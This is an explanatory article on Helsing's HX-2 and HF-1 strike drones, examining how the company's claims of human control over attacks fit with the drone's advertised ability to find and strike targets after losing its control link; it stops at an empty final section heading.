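# Human control and onboard autonomy in Helsing's strike drones

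## What are Helsing's strike drones, and what does "human in the loop" mean?

Helsing is a German defence company based in Munich that develops artificial intelligence for armed forces and makes a strike drone called the HX-2. A strike drone is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that flies to an area, finds its target and destroys itself in hitting it. Armies also call it a loitering munition, because it can circle for a while before it attacks, and newspapers often call it a kamikaze drone. An operator on the ground normally receives the drone's video and sends it commands over a radio or satellite connection called the control link. Helsing promises that a human takes part in every critical decision, but it also advertises the HX-2 as able to find and hit a target after the link has failed. Much of the argument about the drone is about whether both claims can be true on the same flight.

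### The company and its two drones

Gundbert Scherf, Niklas Köhler and Torsten Reil founded Helsing in 2021. Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek, owns at least 17 percent of it and the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab about 5 percent, according to Realtid's *Daniels Eks drönare testas i smyg av USA*. At first, Helsing made only software. Barone (2026), in *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac*, describes the company's later move towards serial production of weapons and reports the company's claim that Ukrainian forces have used its software to recognise targets under heavy jamming.

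The HF-1 dates from Helsing's years as a software company. A Ukrainian company builds the aircraft and Helsing supplies the software. By Helsing's count, Ukraine had received 1,950 HF-1s by July 2025 and had used "several hundred" of them. These figures appear in Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, an account of Helsing's first media day.

Helsing designed the whole HX-2, including the aircraft, but it uses the same software as the HF-1. Helsing (2024) unveiled it on 2 December 2024 as a weapon for mass production at a much lower unit cost than conventional systems. It weighs 12 kilograms, has a range of about 100 kilometres and carries a warhead of up to 4 kilograms. Buyers can choose an anti-tank, anti-structure or general-purpose warhead. Four electric motors on the tail fins drive the drone, and its X-shaped wings let it turn more sharply than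 the HF-1. It reaches its top speed of 220 kilometres an hour in its final approach. Even at that speed, a 100-kilometre flight would take 27 minutes, so the situation on the ground can change considerably between launch and impact.

Another product, Altra, connects the drones with reconnaissance aircraft, artillery and the army's command software. It lets a single operator control several HX-2s at once.

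### Who has ordered or tested them

Ukraine is the main user of these drones. Airforce Technology reports that Helsing agreed in 2024 to supply it with 4,000 HF-1s and that Germany pays for them. An order for 6,000 HX-2s followed in February 2025. Breaking Defense's *Ukraine orders 6,000 loitering munitions from Germany's Helsing* (2025) identifies the funder of that order only as an undisclosed international donor.

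Accounts of the deliveries conflict. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on an internal German defence ministry presentation, in an article that Trud also published in Bulgarian as *Украйна спира разширяването на поръчките за дронове на Helsing*. According to the presentation, Helsing had delivered about half of the 4,000 HF-1s, about 40 percent of those delivered were still in Ukrainian storage, and the parties were converting the rest of the contract to the HX-2. The newer drone had struggled to take off in tests with a Ukrainian regiment and lacked some of its planned AI components. Helsing (2026) called the reporting misleading and replied the same day that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for use at the front, that more than six units had requested it, and that the company was delivering several hundred a month.

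By October 2026 accounts of the drone were more favourable to the company, at least on the sellers' side. A defence industry source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of missions with the HX-2 since October 2025. The source is anonymous and speaks of "our end-users", which suggests a stake in the sale. Analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, cited in 24tv.ua's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*, warned that independent confirmation is currently hard to get. It seems safe to accept that Ukraine uses the drone in combat, but the number of missions is much less certain.

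Germany is also buying the HX-2 for its own armed forces, the Bundeswehr. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved first orders worth 540 million euros from Helsing and its Berlin competitor Stark, the news agency dpa reported in *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026). Each company's contract is worth 268 million euros, with options for up to another billion, according to UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*.

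In the week of 9 November 2026, the Bundeswehr fired HX-2s with live warheads at its test centre in Meppen. The procurement office announced a pass, but *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) points out that it did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many succeeded. The trials covered the approach to the target and the effect of the warhead. The HX-2 was still going through the wider qualification it must pass before German soldiers may use it in service. Firm orders so far cover only the munitions for those tests, according to *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (Großwald, 2026). The Bundeswehr expects first deliveries for training before the end of the year. It plans to equip its armoured brigade in Lithuania from 2027, according to *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne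 erfolgreich ab* (CPM Defence Network, 2026).

Other armies have tested the HX-2 but, as far as is publicly known, have not ordered it in quantity. British soldiers flew it on Salisbury Plain in 2025 while preparing to deploy to Estonia, and Helsing said at the time that France and several other European customers were also testing it. Axios' *U.S. troops test German-made Helsing attack drones in Europe* (2026) reports that American troops tested it in spring 2026 during Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania. According to UNITED24 Media, Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said afterwards that soldiers had used the drone for reconnaissance as well as attack because it could find and track targets with its onboard vision software and fly under jamming.

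### Why control links fail near the front

Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies that the other side's equipment uses. It works well against drones because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator's transmitter is 50 kilometres from the drone and an enemy jammer of the same power is 5 kilometres from it, the noise reaches the drone's receiver 100 times as strong as the commands do. Engineers can reduce this difference with directional antennas or by hopping between frequencies, but the defender is still closer to the place under attack. Three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front had cut the connection between Helsing's drones and their operators.

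The curve of the earth sets a limit even where nobody is jamming. Most drone radios need a more or less clear line between the two antennas. Over flat ground the greatest distance is roughly

*d* ≈ 4.12 (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *d* is in kilometres and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a ground antenna on a 10-metre mast, a drone 100 kilometres away has to stay about 450 metres up to remain in contact. At 20 metres above the ground the same link reaches only some 31 kilometres. A drone at the far end of its range would therefore lose a direct link at some point in its dive, simply because it is going down. A vertical dive from 450 metres at top speed takes about seven seconds, and one at an angle of 30 degrees about fifteen. Jamming can take the link away much earlier, and for much longer.

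A relay aircraft or a satellite can extend a drone's radio link beyond the horizon, and many Ukrainian drones depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Rozouvan's source said that Russian jamming of Starlink keeps other drones from reaching targets near the city of Donetsk, and SpaceX has said that the service is not active in Russia. 24tv.ua reports that SpaceX has also limited moving terminals to about 160 kilometres an hour, which is below the HX-2's top speed. The HX-2 works without Starlink, using its own radio channel. Helsing does not disclose the channel's characteristics, so outsiders cannot calculate its range or how much jamming it withstands.

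Satellite navigation is a separate weak point from the control link, though advertising often groups both under "jamming". A drone that loses satellite navigation no longer has a reliable position. If the control link fails, the operator cannot direct the drone, even though it may still have a reliable position.

Manufacturers deal with both by moving work from the operator and the satellites onto the aircraft. Calibre Defence lists three such functions on the HX-2. For navigation, a downward-facing camera photographs the terrain, and software compares hundreds of features in the images with a stored map. For terminal guidance, the steering from the start of the attack run to impact, the software keeps the target in the camera image and corrects the course without help from the ground. The third function is automatic target recognition, in which software detects objects in sensor images and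 sorts them into classes such as tank or truck.

Meta-Defense (2025) observes that the weapon's effect no longer depends on the data link alone, so a defender who relies only on electronic warfare has a harder time stopping it. Janes, the defence publisher, took Helsing's claim to mean that an HX-2 cut off from its operator could still search for, identify and engage targets. These are different tasks, and the operator's role in the attack depends heavily on which of them the drone takes over.

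### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for that part comes from the idea of a control loop, in which sensors gather information, a person or machine decides, the weapon acts, and the result feeds back. One example attack shows the main arrangements. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft reports a tank at the edge of a wood, 40 kilometres away. An operator launches a strike drone towards the coordinates. When the drone arrives, its recognition software marks an object in the video as a tank.

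With a **human in the loop**, the drone keeps circling while the operator studies the video, judges whether this is the reported tank and whether anyone else is close to it, and then approves or refuses the attack. The drone cannot attack without that approval. Confirmation means accepting that the object the drone has located is the one to attack.

With a **human on the loop**, the drone begins its attack run on the marked object without waiting for human approval. The operator watches and can stop the attack.

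With the **human out of the loop**, nobody can approve or stop the attack. The drone attacks whatever its software has matched to the target description.

An operator may watch the same video whether they are in the loop or on the loop, but the drone acts differently if they send no message. With a human in the loop it does not attack, while with a human on the loop it goes ahead. No message can arrive when the link is broken, so a human on the loop is out of the loop until the link returns, unless the drone is programmed to break off the attack when it loses contact.

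Approval in advance is more reliable, but it also has a gap, because the operator gives it before the attack is finished. If the link fails after that, the approval stands and the operator can no longer withdraw it.

The exact wording of official statements therefore matters. In the text that CPM Defence Network published, the Bundeswehr says loitering munitions engage targets after a decision by the operator, which is human in the loop. On its *HX-2* product page, Helsing promises a human "in or on the loop for all critical decisions", which allows either arrangement.

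### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. According to the committee's 2021 position, the weapon triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, so the person who activated it does not choose, and may not know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

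A landmine meets this definition in a crude way, because whoever buries it does not know who will step on it. A guided missile that a gunner has locked onto a particular tank does not meet it, even if its steering is advanced, because the gunner chose the tank.

People use the word "autonomous" far more loosely than that, which causes a good deal of confusion about strike drones. It can refer to flying, as when an HX-2 finds its way by comparing camera images with a map, and few people object to that. It can refer to searching, when software scans a wood for vehicles and reports what it detects. It can also refer to selecting a target to destroy and attacking it, the two functions in the Red Cross definition. Even for attacks the word can mislead, because a drone that steers itself through the last seconds towards a tank is carrying out a human choice if the operator confirmed that tank,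 but not if only the software picked it.

A manufacturer can therefore correctly say that its drone is autonomous but is not an autonomous weapon. The same HX-2, with the same software, could fall outside the Red Cross definition on one flight and inside it on the next, depending on whether the operator had chosen a specific target before contact ended and on what the drone's programming allows it to do afterwards. This raises the question of how much of the decision is still human once the operator can no longer see or stop the drone.

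## What has Helsing said about who decides to use lethal force?

Helsing has answered this question publicly since the day it unveiled the HX-2, but its wording has varied, and some of the answers are available only in a reporter's summary. The wording matters because changing "in the loop" to "on the loop" can mean that nobody has to approve the attack.

### The launch and the website

In the press release of 2 December 2024, co-founder Gundbert Scherf said the HX-2 provided autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight". Helsing did not explain in the release what full control means once the drone stops receiving commands. Scherf added only that electronic warfare had threatened soldiers' ability to act and that the company was restoring it to operators.

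Helsing's most candid statement on the subject is in the ethics text of *Dedication To Mission*, the web page where the company introduces itself. The text was online by February 2025, and Helsing still used the same wording in 2026. Helsing calls the topic of a human in the loop "well established", but adds that how well a person can check an AI system depends heavily on "cognitive load, perceived reliability of the AI, fatigue and UX design" (the layout of the operator's screens and controls).

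So Helsing acknowledges that a person can approve an attack without properly checking it. If 20 drones reach their target areas within two minutes and each needs confirmation from the same operator, the operator has an average of six seconds per video, yet is formally in the loop for all 20 attacks. This example is invented, but the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform reported from Helsing's headquarters, in *Combat AI from Europe*, that one operator can control dozens of drones. Helsing writes in the ethics text that it works on these problems daily, but it does not give a maximum number of drones per operator or a minimum time for looking at a target.

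Another aim in the same text is to "give sovereign democracies control over the ethical decisions and trade-offs involved". On a plain reading, this leaves the final decision to the government that buys the weapon. Helsing still has a say in which governments can buy, and mentions guidelines for assessing potential customer countries. But it is unclear from the ethics text whether Helsing would refuse to supply an approved customer with a drone that attacks without confirmation.

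Helsing's best-known statement, that a human is "in or on the loop for all critical decisions", appears twice on the HX-2 product page, first as a description of the product and then as a principle the company believes in. Helsing says that enforcing this principle takes conviction and technological leadership when adversaries take shortcuts, but does not say how it enforces it. The wording was the same in April 2025 and January 2026, and Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone* still attributed the statement to the company after the American trials in Lithuania in spring 2026.

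Helsing's promise of human control over critical decisions is consistent with its drones' advertised ability to attack without a signal if a person makes all those decisions before the signal is lost. The promise would also hold if Helsing does not count the attack itself as a critical decision, but it would then be much weaker.

Trade journalists sometimes strengthen Helsing's wording when they repeat it. Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* says the operator stays "in the loop for all strike decisions". It omits Helsing's "or on" after "in" and replaces "critical" with "strike". A reader would reasonably conclude that no HX-2 can attack without approval, which Helsing does not promise on its product page.

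### The media day in July 2025

Simon Brünjes, Helsing's vice-president of sales, spoke the most about human control at the company's media day in Munich, and at least five publications reported what he said. Their accounts agree on the main point but differ in how firm they make the company's position sound.

Ukrinform's correspondent asked Brünjes whether the drone could carry on alone after losing the signal, then locate and strike a target. "Technically, yes," he replied, but Helsing was not implementing that feature for Ukrainian forces "at this time" because the drones were operating on Ukrainian territory. "We want the system to remain under human control," he said, adding that there was a fine moral line the company was careful to observe. Sifted's *Inside Helsing* (2025) has a shorter version of the same answer, in which the drone could "technically" fly its missions autonomously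 but Helsing was not using it that way for now.

According to Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), Brünjes told journalists that a person must approve each attack and that Helsing had decided, for moral reasons, against full autonomy and against decisions passed from machine to machine. He had seen targets near the front line that were close to Ukrainian kindergartens and civilian traffic. In such a place, he said, "you want to have a human being making the decision and not the machine".

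Brünjes then said, in Resilience Media's paraphrase, that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be a different question, because an enemy without the same scruples might gain capabilities that the West could not match. By the same account, he said Europe should be aware of the ethical questions but could not lose a war over them. The human sign-off is therefore a policy for present conditions. His reason for it, that civilians are close to the target, would still apply in a larger war, and in many places there would be more civilians nearby, but keeping the rule might then put the West at a military disadvantage.

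In *Ukraine conflict*, a report for Janes, Fiorenza instead describes Brünjes as saying that Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition at all, to avoid hitting places such as kindergartens. That is hard to reconcile with the drone Helsing advertises, which has to recognise objects to find a reported target. Brünjes may have meant only that the software would not choose targets without a person, but the summary is too short to tell which he meant.

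The sentence that reads most like a company pledge was written by a journalist, Waldemar Geiger, in an article Calibre Defence republished from the German trade site Hartpunkt. Geiger writes that Helsing could technically hand the decision to attack over to the AI as well, but leaves it to humans for ethical reasons. He adds that this matches both the company's commitment and Western armed forces' demand for a human in the loop. Brünjes' own words support the claim that it is technically feasible. But Geiger leaves out "at this time" and the reference to Ukraine, which makes a restriction for one customer in one war look like a general principle.

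None of the accounts makes clear whether the missing feature is finished but switched off or still needs development. The difference affects only how soon the feature could be used, and the delay may be short. Helsing lists over-the-air updates among the HX-2's features, and Brünjes told Sifted that engineers in Ukraine were making overnight changes to the system. An update could also remove a rule that exists only in software, unless the customer or Helsing has a procedure to prevent it.

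Other Helsing managers talked about autonomy that day without saying who should decide to kill. Scherf complained to the journalists that Europeans always discuss AI in terms of risks and dangers, and Ukrinform quotes him calling restraint without the ability to act "nothing more than weakness". Torsten Reil, the third founder, spoke about Russian tank production, research spending and the company's independence. Antoine Bordes, the chief scientist, presented Area 9, an internal group for experimental products, but could answer few questions about it on the record. The published accounts of the day do not quote Reil or Bordes on human approval of attacks.

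Helsing also showed Centaur, an AI agent that had flown a Gripen fighter in tests over the Baltic Sea. According to Ukrinform, once the pilot had activated it, the agent made all the decisions about manoeuvres and engaging targets against a second Gripen flown by a human. Nobody's life depended on those decisions, but the test shows that Helsing builds and demonstrates software that can make them. In September 2025 Helsing presented the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft "engineered for fully autonomous operations" in places where communications fail. That phrase could refer only to flying, and Helsing did not say in its description of the aircraft who would authorise the use of its weapons.

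### Two founders in 2026

In February 2026, when the Bundestag had not yet approved the purchase of the HX-2, Scherf responded to critics of AI-assisted weapons in an interview with *Der Spiegel*. According to the news agency dts Nachrichtenagentur, he said, "Wir bauen keine autonomen Killermaschinen" (we do not build autonomous killing machines), and added, "Bei uns trifft keine Maschine eine Entscheidung" (at Helsing, no machine makes a decision).

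Scherf's second sentence cannot be literally true, because the HX-2's software already decides whether an object looks like a tank. He presumably meant the decision to attack. If so, his statement is stronger than the one on the product page, which also allows a human on the loop.

According to dts Nachrichtenagentur's summary, Scherf also said that the AI only automates reconnaissance, which saves soldiers from evaluating image after image and leaves them more time for human decisions. That may be a fair description of Helsing's analysis software, but not of the HX-2, because Helsing says the drone's onboard AI also helps it engage targets. It is unclear from the short agency report whether Scherf was talking about the drone at that point or about the company's work in general.

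His fellow founder Niklas Köhler used, or at least accepted, a different label when he briefed a small group of journalists on the HX-2's development in 2026. According to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, an English version of another Hartpunkt report, Helsing "sees the HX-2 as a precision weapon with an operator on the loop". The report doesn't present this sentence as a direct quotation, so the wording may be the journalist's and not Köhler's.

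The label "on the loop" does not fit the procedure the article goes on to describe, which puts a human in the loop because the operator must confirm the located target before the drone attacks. The label may refer to the flight as a whole. The article contrasts the HX-2 with drones that need a pilot throughout, and an operator who watches an automatic flight and steps in only to confirm the target could loosely be described as "on" the loop for most of it. But the article also says that drones like the HX-2 can complete missions "even without human input", which would rule out the confirmation. Hartpunkt had linked the same drone to a human in the loop at least seven months earlier, so the change could reflect a shift at Helsing or just a loose use of terms. Loose use seems more likely on this evidence, because the reported procedure still includes the operator's approval.

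### Clarity and the approval of targets

Helsing's most detailed promises about human approval concern Clarity, software it launched on 11 November 2026, rather than its strike drones. Clarity compares satellite images, drone video, radio signals and written reports, identifies possible targets and prepares the data for a weapon. CNA's *Helsing enters market for battlefield software built on combat data*, a Reuters report on the launch, says human operators "remain responsible for approving any strike". Kyiv Independent's *Helsing launches European alternative to Palantir’s military AI*, drawing on the company's press release, describes the approval more narrowly, as covering every target and every handover to a weapon.

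In *Neue Software von Helsing*, a report for the German broadcaster ZDF, Trams quotes Simon Pfeiffer, who heads the Clarity programme, as saying that the human decision-maker has the final say with a system like Clarity and that it has to be that way. Trams observes that this control has not yet been proven reliable in practice under extreme time pressure. Helsing's own ethics text also gives reason to doubt its reliability under such pressure.

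The safeguards around the approval are more specific than anything Helsing has published about the HX-2. Clarity proposes a target only if independent sources agree and the software's confidence is high. According to Mediafax's *Europa dezvoltă un sistem militar cu sute de agenți AI* (2026), an operator then examines the evidence, selects the target and authorises its transfer to the weapon, and the system records each decision and who made it. Playtech's *Un sistem AI european promite să identifice ținte militare în câteva secunde* adds that the procedure includes checks against the law and the rules of engagement, and that the software blocks the next step when the evidence is insufficient or out of date. All of this comes from the manufacturer, and both outlets note that the launch material contained no independent evaluation in combat conditions.

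It is less clear what the operator has approved when the weapon is a strike drone. A long-range missile needs exact coordinates, but an autonomous strike drone, as 24 Kanal's *Від розвідки до удару за секунди* explains, may instead need the target's characteristics, a search area and mission parameters. For example, an operator might authorise a handover for a tank in a wood two kilometres across after checking satellite pictures and reports of that tank, but without seeing the object that the drone will pick out when it arrives half an hour later. If the drone then requests confirmation, a person makes a second decision with current video. If it does not or cannot request confirmation, the handover was the only human decision about the target.

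Pfeiffer's statement would be true in either case, because it promises only that a person authorises the transfer. The question could soon matter in practice. Helsing thinks the Bundeswehr could use Clarity within months, and Trams names the armoured brigade in Lithuania, which is also due to receive the HX-2, as a possible first user. Helsing has not said whether any armed force already uses the software.

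### How the promises differ

A simple way to compare the statements is to ask what happens if the operator sends the weapon no message at all.

| Statement | Whose words | May the weapon attack if the operator sends nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| "Full human control and oversight" (Scherf, December 2024) | His own, in a press release | Not stated |
| "In or on the loop for all critical decisions" (HX-2 page, 2025 and 2026) | The company's | No if "in", yes if "on" |
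| Human sign-off in Ukraine "at this time" (Brünjes, July 2025) | Partly his own, partly reporters' paraphrase | No, under present policy |
| "No machine takes a decision" (Scherf, February 2026) | His own, through a news agency | No, if he meant the decision to attack |
| "Operator on the loop" (Köhler's briefing, 2026) | Probably the reporter's | Yes by the label, no by the procedure described |
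| A person approves every target and handover (Clarity, November 2026) | The company's, as reported | No target reaches the weapon; what the weapon does afterwards is not stated |

Only the product page and the report on Köhler's briefing leave open the possibility of an attack without human approval, and the report probably does so by accident. Everyone who described an attack procedure for the HX-2 included human approval, so it is reasonable to believe that Helsing currently sets up the drone to require it. However, the wording Helsing chose for its product page would still be true if the company dropped that requirement.

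"Critical decisions" is even vaguer than "in or on". A strike involves decisions to launch, to treat a particular object as the target, to begin the dive and sometimes to break it off. If all four are critical, a drone that has lost its link must not begin an attack, and even finishing one is a problem because nobody can decide to break it off. If only the launch is critical, Helsing could truthfully use the same sentence for a drone that a person sends into an area with a description of a tank, leaving the rest to the software.

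The statements also differ in kind. Scherf's remarks are public assurances, and the formula on the product page is part description and part statement of belief. Brünjes described a policy and said that it depended on the circumstances. None of these statements refers to a contract clause obliging Helsing to keep human approval, or to a software lock that a customer could not remove. The blocks and records in Clarity come closest to an enforceable rule, if they work as the company says, but they govern the transfer of data to a weapon, not its behaviour in the air.

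### What Helsing has not published

Three documents would settle much of this. The first is a written lost-link rule that specifies what the HX-2 does at each stage of a mission when contact fails. Brünjes described parts of one to journalists, including a return to the last point of contact, but only in a spoken answer about one customer's drones. The second is a definition of "critical decisions". The third is an outside audit of whether the drone and its operators behave as the company claims.

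Helsing offers none of the three documents on its HX-2 page or in its ethics text, and no press release title in its *Latest News* from September 2025 to June 2026 announces one. An army could hardly train operators without knowing what the drone does when the link drops, so military customers may well have received such documents in confidence, but the public cannot check them.

Helsing's position on audits is mixed. In its ethics text, the company calls for technology that is "understandable, transparent and auditable", though technology can be auditable without anyone having audited it. *Software Defined Assurance*, a Helsing white paper on how to show that military systems are fit for use, argues that existing methods suit software poorly and slow down innovation and investment. This argument has some merit, because an approval that takes two years is of little use for a drone whose software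 changes overnight. But frequent changes make outside checks more necessary, because an inspector who confirmed in March that the HX-2 waits for human approval could not vouch for the version flying in April.

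## What does the drone do by itself once the control link is lost?

The fullest public account of an HX-2 attack comes from Niklas Köhler's 2026 briefing, as UAS Vision reproduced it. The article describes six steps and who acts at each one. Whether a step needs a link mostly follows from what is done in it and by whom.

| Step | Who or what acts | Is the control link necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Target report with coordinates and a description, such as a main battle tank in position | Reconnaissance finds the target; the crew passes the report to the drone | Not if the crew loads the report before launch |
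| Launch command | The operator | Not for the launch itself, though a crew may want to connect first |
| Flight to the target area | The drone | No |
| Search for the reported target | The drone | No |
| Confirmation that the located object is the one to attack | The operator | Yes |
| Attack | The drone | No, but the operator cannot intervene without it |

According to Rozouvan (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, a crew can use Helsing's ground station to upload a mission to a drone, take control of it and designate a target. If the link is lost in mid-flight, the drone can still fly a mission it already carries, but the crew can't take control of it or change its target.

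After launch, the operator's confirmation is the only step that needs a link. The drone has to send video to the operator and receive the approval back, so losing the link in either direction prevents confirmation.

A Ukrainian crew described much the same sequence in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The commander, call sign Black, said his crew normally flies towards a target reconnaissance pilots have found, although the HX-2 can also identify targets itself. Once the pilot confirms the target the software has selected, the drone flies on alone.

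On the flight DW watched near Pokrovsk, however, the crew seems to have done more than Köhler's account suggests. It included a pilot and a navigator, and they gave up when the sky clouded over and the pilot had trouble navigating. This may be because operators can choose how much the drone does by itself. Barone reports that Helsing's training simulator offers several autonomy modes, from highly assisted to more manual control.

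### What the three onboard functions do

The drone navigates by matching camera images to a stored map. A walker can do the same with a paper map, because a church tower, a bend in the river and a railway bridge seen together fit only one place. Calibre Defence reports that the HX-2 can do this in daylight and in limited visibility. The matching gives the drone its position but does not identify what is below it.

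Helsing has tested the HX-2 under jamming. A company representative told Rozouvan that the drone flew for three weeks in Portugal in autumn 2026 without satellite navigation, including during the approach and at the target. But the representative was talking about satellite signals, so the tests show little about what the drone does when the control link fails.

The automatic target recognition software sorts objects on the ground into classes and also makes "context-related comparisons", according to Calibre Defence, which does not explain the term. Presumably this means something like rating a vehicle shape as more likely to be a vehicle if it is on a forest track than if it is on a roof.

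Re-identification is harder because the drone must find a particular object again. If there are three tanks in the wood, recognition can establish that all three are tanks, but the drone still has to work out which one was reported. If an operator has already selected a tank in the video, the software can compare new images with earlier ones. If the drone has only coordinates and the words "main battle tank", it can look for a tank near those coordinates, but a different tank that has since replaced the reported one would fit the description equally well. Helsing doesn't say what information the HX-2 needs before the company counts a target as re-identified.

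Terminal tracking begins once an object has been selected, and the software then follows that object from image to image. According to UAS Vision, Köhler stressed that this is difficult near the ground, where the wind is different from that at 200 or 300 metres and the target may be moving. The drone can recover from mistakes earlier in the flight, but a single mistake in the final dive can crash it.

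In principle, a tracker can follow an object without identifying it, so if it had locked onto a bus, it would follow the bus. The tracking therefore carries out the earlier selection, whether that selection was good or bad. Army Recognition accurately describes the overall design as moving part of the guidance burden from the operator and the radio link to the drone's own perception and software, though steering towards a chosen tank is a very different task from choosing it.

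All this describes the HX-2 as advertised. The early examples in Bloomberg's report lacked some of the planned AI components.

### Three ways to lose the link

What the loss of the link means for human control depends on when it happens and on what happens next.

- **Case A:** the operator confirms the target, the link then fails, and the drone completes the attack on that target.
- **Case B:** the link fails before confirmation, when the drone holds only coordinates and a description of the target.
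- **Case C:** the link fails after confirmation and the scene then changes. Civilians arrive, the crew surrenders, or the tracker moves to another object.

The published sequence covers Case A. Köhler describes the drone as attacking autonomously after confirmation, and Calibre Defence says that its tracking lets it hit the target even if the data link fails. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, which summarises a video by the state-owned outlet UNITED24 Media, gives a matching account from the Ukrainian 59th Brigade's side, in which the drone continues after the operator has locked onto the target, even if the radio link breaks completely. The article gives both jamming and the radio horizon as reasons for this design, so Case A can be an ordinary part of a long-range attack.

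### Can it attack without a confirmation?

Case B is unsettled. Helsing's product page says the HX-2 can find a target, recognise it again and attack it "even without a signal or a continuous data connection". Taken literally, this means the drone can arrive out of contact, find something that matches its report and attack it. In Köhler's sequence, the drone would have to wait for a person after finding the object.

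Trade publications have mostly taken the company's statements literally, as Janes did in Rozouvan's *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*. Portal Obronny's *Pancerny Mercedes 4x4 z rojem dronów sterowanych AI?* (2026) reports more specifically that the drone can identify targets without satellite navigation or radio, and that it selects them according to mission parameters entered before launch. Meta-Defense describes the drone as searching and striking after a link failure "while an operator remains in or on the loop", but it is hard to see how an operator could do so without a link. All three articles seem to rest on Helsing's own material, so they add little independent evidence.

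Helsing's sentence can also be read more narrowly, to mean that the drone doesn't need a *continuous* connection as long as contact returns for long enough to send a picture and receive an approval. The drone might search out of contact, climb until the link comes back, get approval and lose the link again in the dive. It would then have searched, re-identified and engaged without a continuous connection, but a person would still have approved the attack. The words "without a signal" fit this reading less well, unless Helsing means that each task, rather than the whole attack, can run without a signal.

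Statements about Ukraine favour the narrower reading, at least for drones used there. Simon Brünjes said in July 2025 that an attack after signal loss was technically possible but that Helsing was not implementing it for Ukrainian forces. Soldiers' complaints are consistent with this. Black told DW that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare, although Helsing calls it immune. Both claims make sense if jamming can prevent an attack only before confirmation. The crews in DraftIDF's account also blamed some failed missions on extreme signal loss, which should matter much less to a drone that can attack without approval. These complaints are weak evidence, however, because the soldiers may have meant other effects of jamming.

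Most likely, the HX-2 has much of the software it would need for Case B, but Helsing did not let the Ukrainian drones use it that way when Brünjes spoke. There is even less evidence for the other armies. The German trials in November 2026 do not settle the question, because UA.News reports that the drones had to hit *designated* targets.

### What happens if it may not attack?

A drone that reaches the target area out of contact and is not allowed to attack could circle until contact returns, fly back, land, crash in an empty field or destroy itself. Apart from the return to the last point of contact that Brünjes described for Ukraine, Helsing has not said what the HX-2 does, how long it waits or whether it can destroy itself. The drone can circle, but this does not mean it does so when contact fails.

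The choice matters because waiting uses up the battery. An HX-2 with a range of 100 kilometres that flies 70 to reach its target area has 30 left. At 120 kilometres an hour (an assumption, since Helsing does not publish a cruising speed), it can circle for about 15 minutes. Flying 20 kilometres back to the last point of contact would take 10 of those minutes. If the link is not restored there, the drone will come down with a warhead that may still be armed, which would endanger people living below.

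### How much can change after confirmation

At the HX-2's top speed of 220 kilometres an hour, the drone covers about 61 metres a second. If it still has a distance *d* to fly at speed *v* when the link fails, then a target moving at speed *u* can travel

*s* = *d* × *u* / *v*

before impact. For a vehicle at 30 kilometres an hour, that is 30/220, or about 14 percent of the distance the drone still has to cover.

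| Distance left when the link fails | Time to impact | A vehicle at 30 km/h moves | A person walking at 5 km/h moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 m, the last three seconds | 3 s | 25 m | 4 m |
| 900 m, a 30-degree dive from 450 m | 15 s | about 120 m | 20 m |
| 5 km | 82 s | about 680 m | about 110 m |

Published speeds differ a little. Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine* gives a maximum of 250 kilometres an hour, which would shorten the 82 seconds to 72. The "over 200" in Fiorenza's report would allow up to 90 seconds. The drone would probably take longer than any of these times to cover 5 kilometres, because it reaches its top speed only in the final approach.

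Köhler called the last three seconds decisive for a hit. A child can step out of a doorway in that time, and a tank can move a few times its own length. But losing the link this late takes very little control away from the operator. Even with a perfect link, the operator would have to notice the change, understand it and send a command, and the drone would then have to pull out of its dive with far less than 183 metres to spare.

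In 82 seconds, however, the tank can drive out of a field and into a village, a bus doing 60 kilometres an hour can arrive from well over a kilometre away, or the crew can climb out and raise their hands. An operator with working video could see any of this and would often have time to react, assuming that the drone accepts a command to stop after confirmation. Without the link, the operator can do neither, and the approval given 82 seconds earlier still stands.

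That is Case C, and Helsing has not published any description of a function that would check for people near the target and break off the attack. If the software follows a tank into a village, it is working as designed. Black told DW that the drone still cannot detect whether a target has already been destroyed. If another weapon has hit the tank in the meantime, the HX-2 could dive at a wreck with medics around it.

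Five kilometres may be too high an estimate of the drone's distance from the target when an operator confirms the attack. Helsing does not say how far away the HX-2's camera can show a vehicle clearly enough for an operator to do so. But operators who expect to lose the link as the drone descends have a reason to confirm early, because waiting for a better view risks ending up in Case B with no attack. Confirming from further away avoids that risk, but it lengthens the time in which Case C can arise and means approving the target from a smaller, less detailed image.

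The operator may lose sight of the target even without jamming. A Russian Telegram channel, quoted by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, claims that the HX-2 switches off its video transmitter when it attacks. Nobody has verified this, and Helsing has not described such a feature. If it is true, an operator might be able to send a command during the dive, but without video from the drone to guide it. A second aircraft can sometimes provide a view of the target. A reconnaissance drone filmed the successful strike on a truck, and soldiers later showed the footage to DW's reporter. But such a view is of little use for stopping an attack if commands no longer reach the weapon.

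### What the planned features would add

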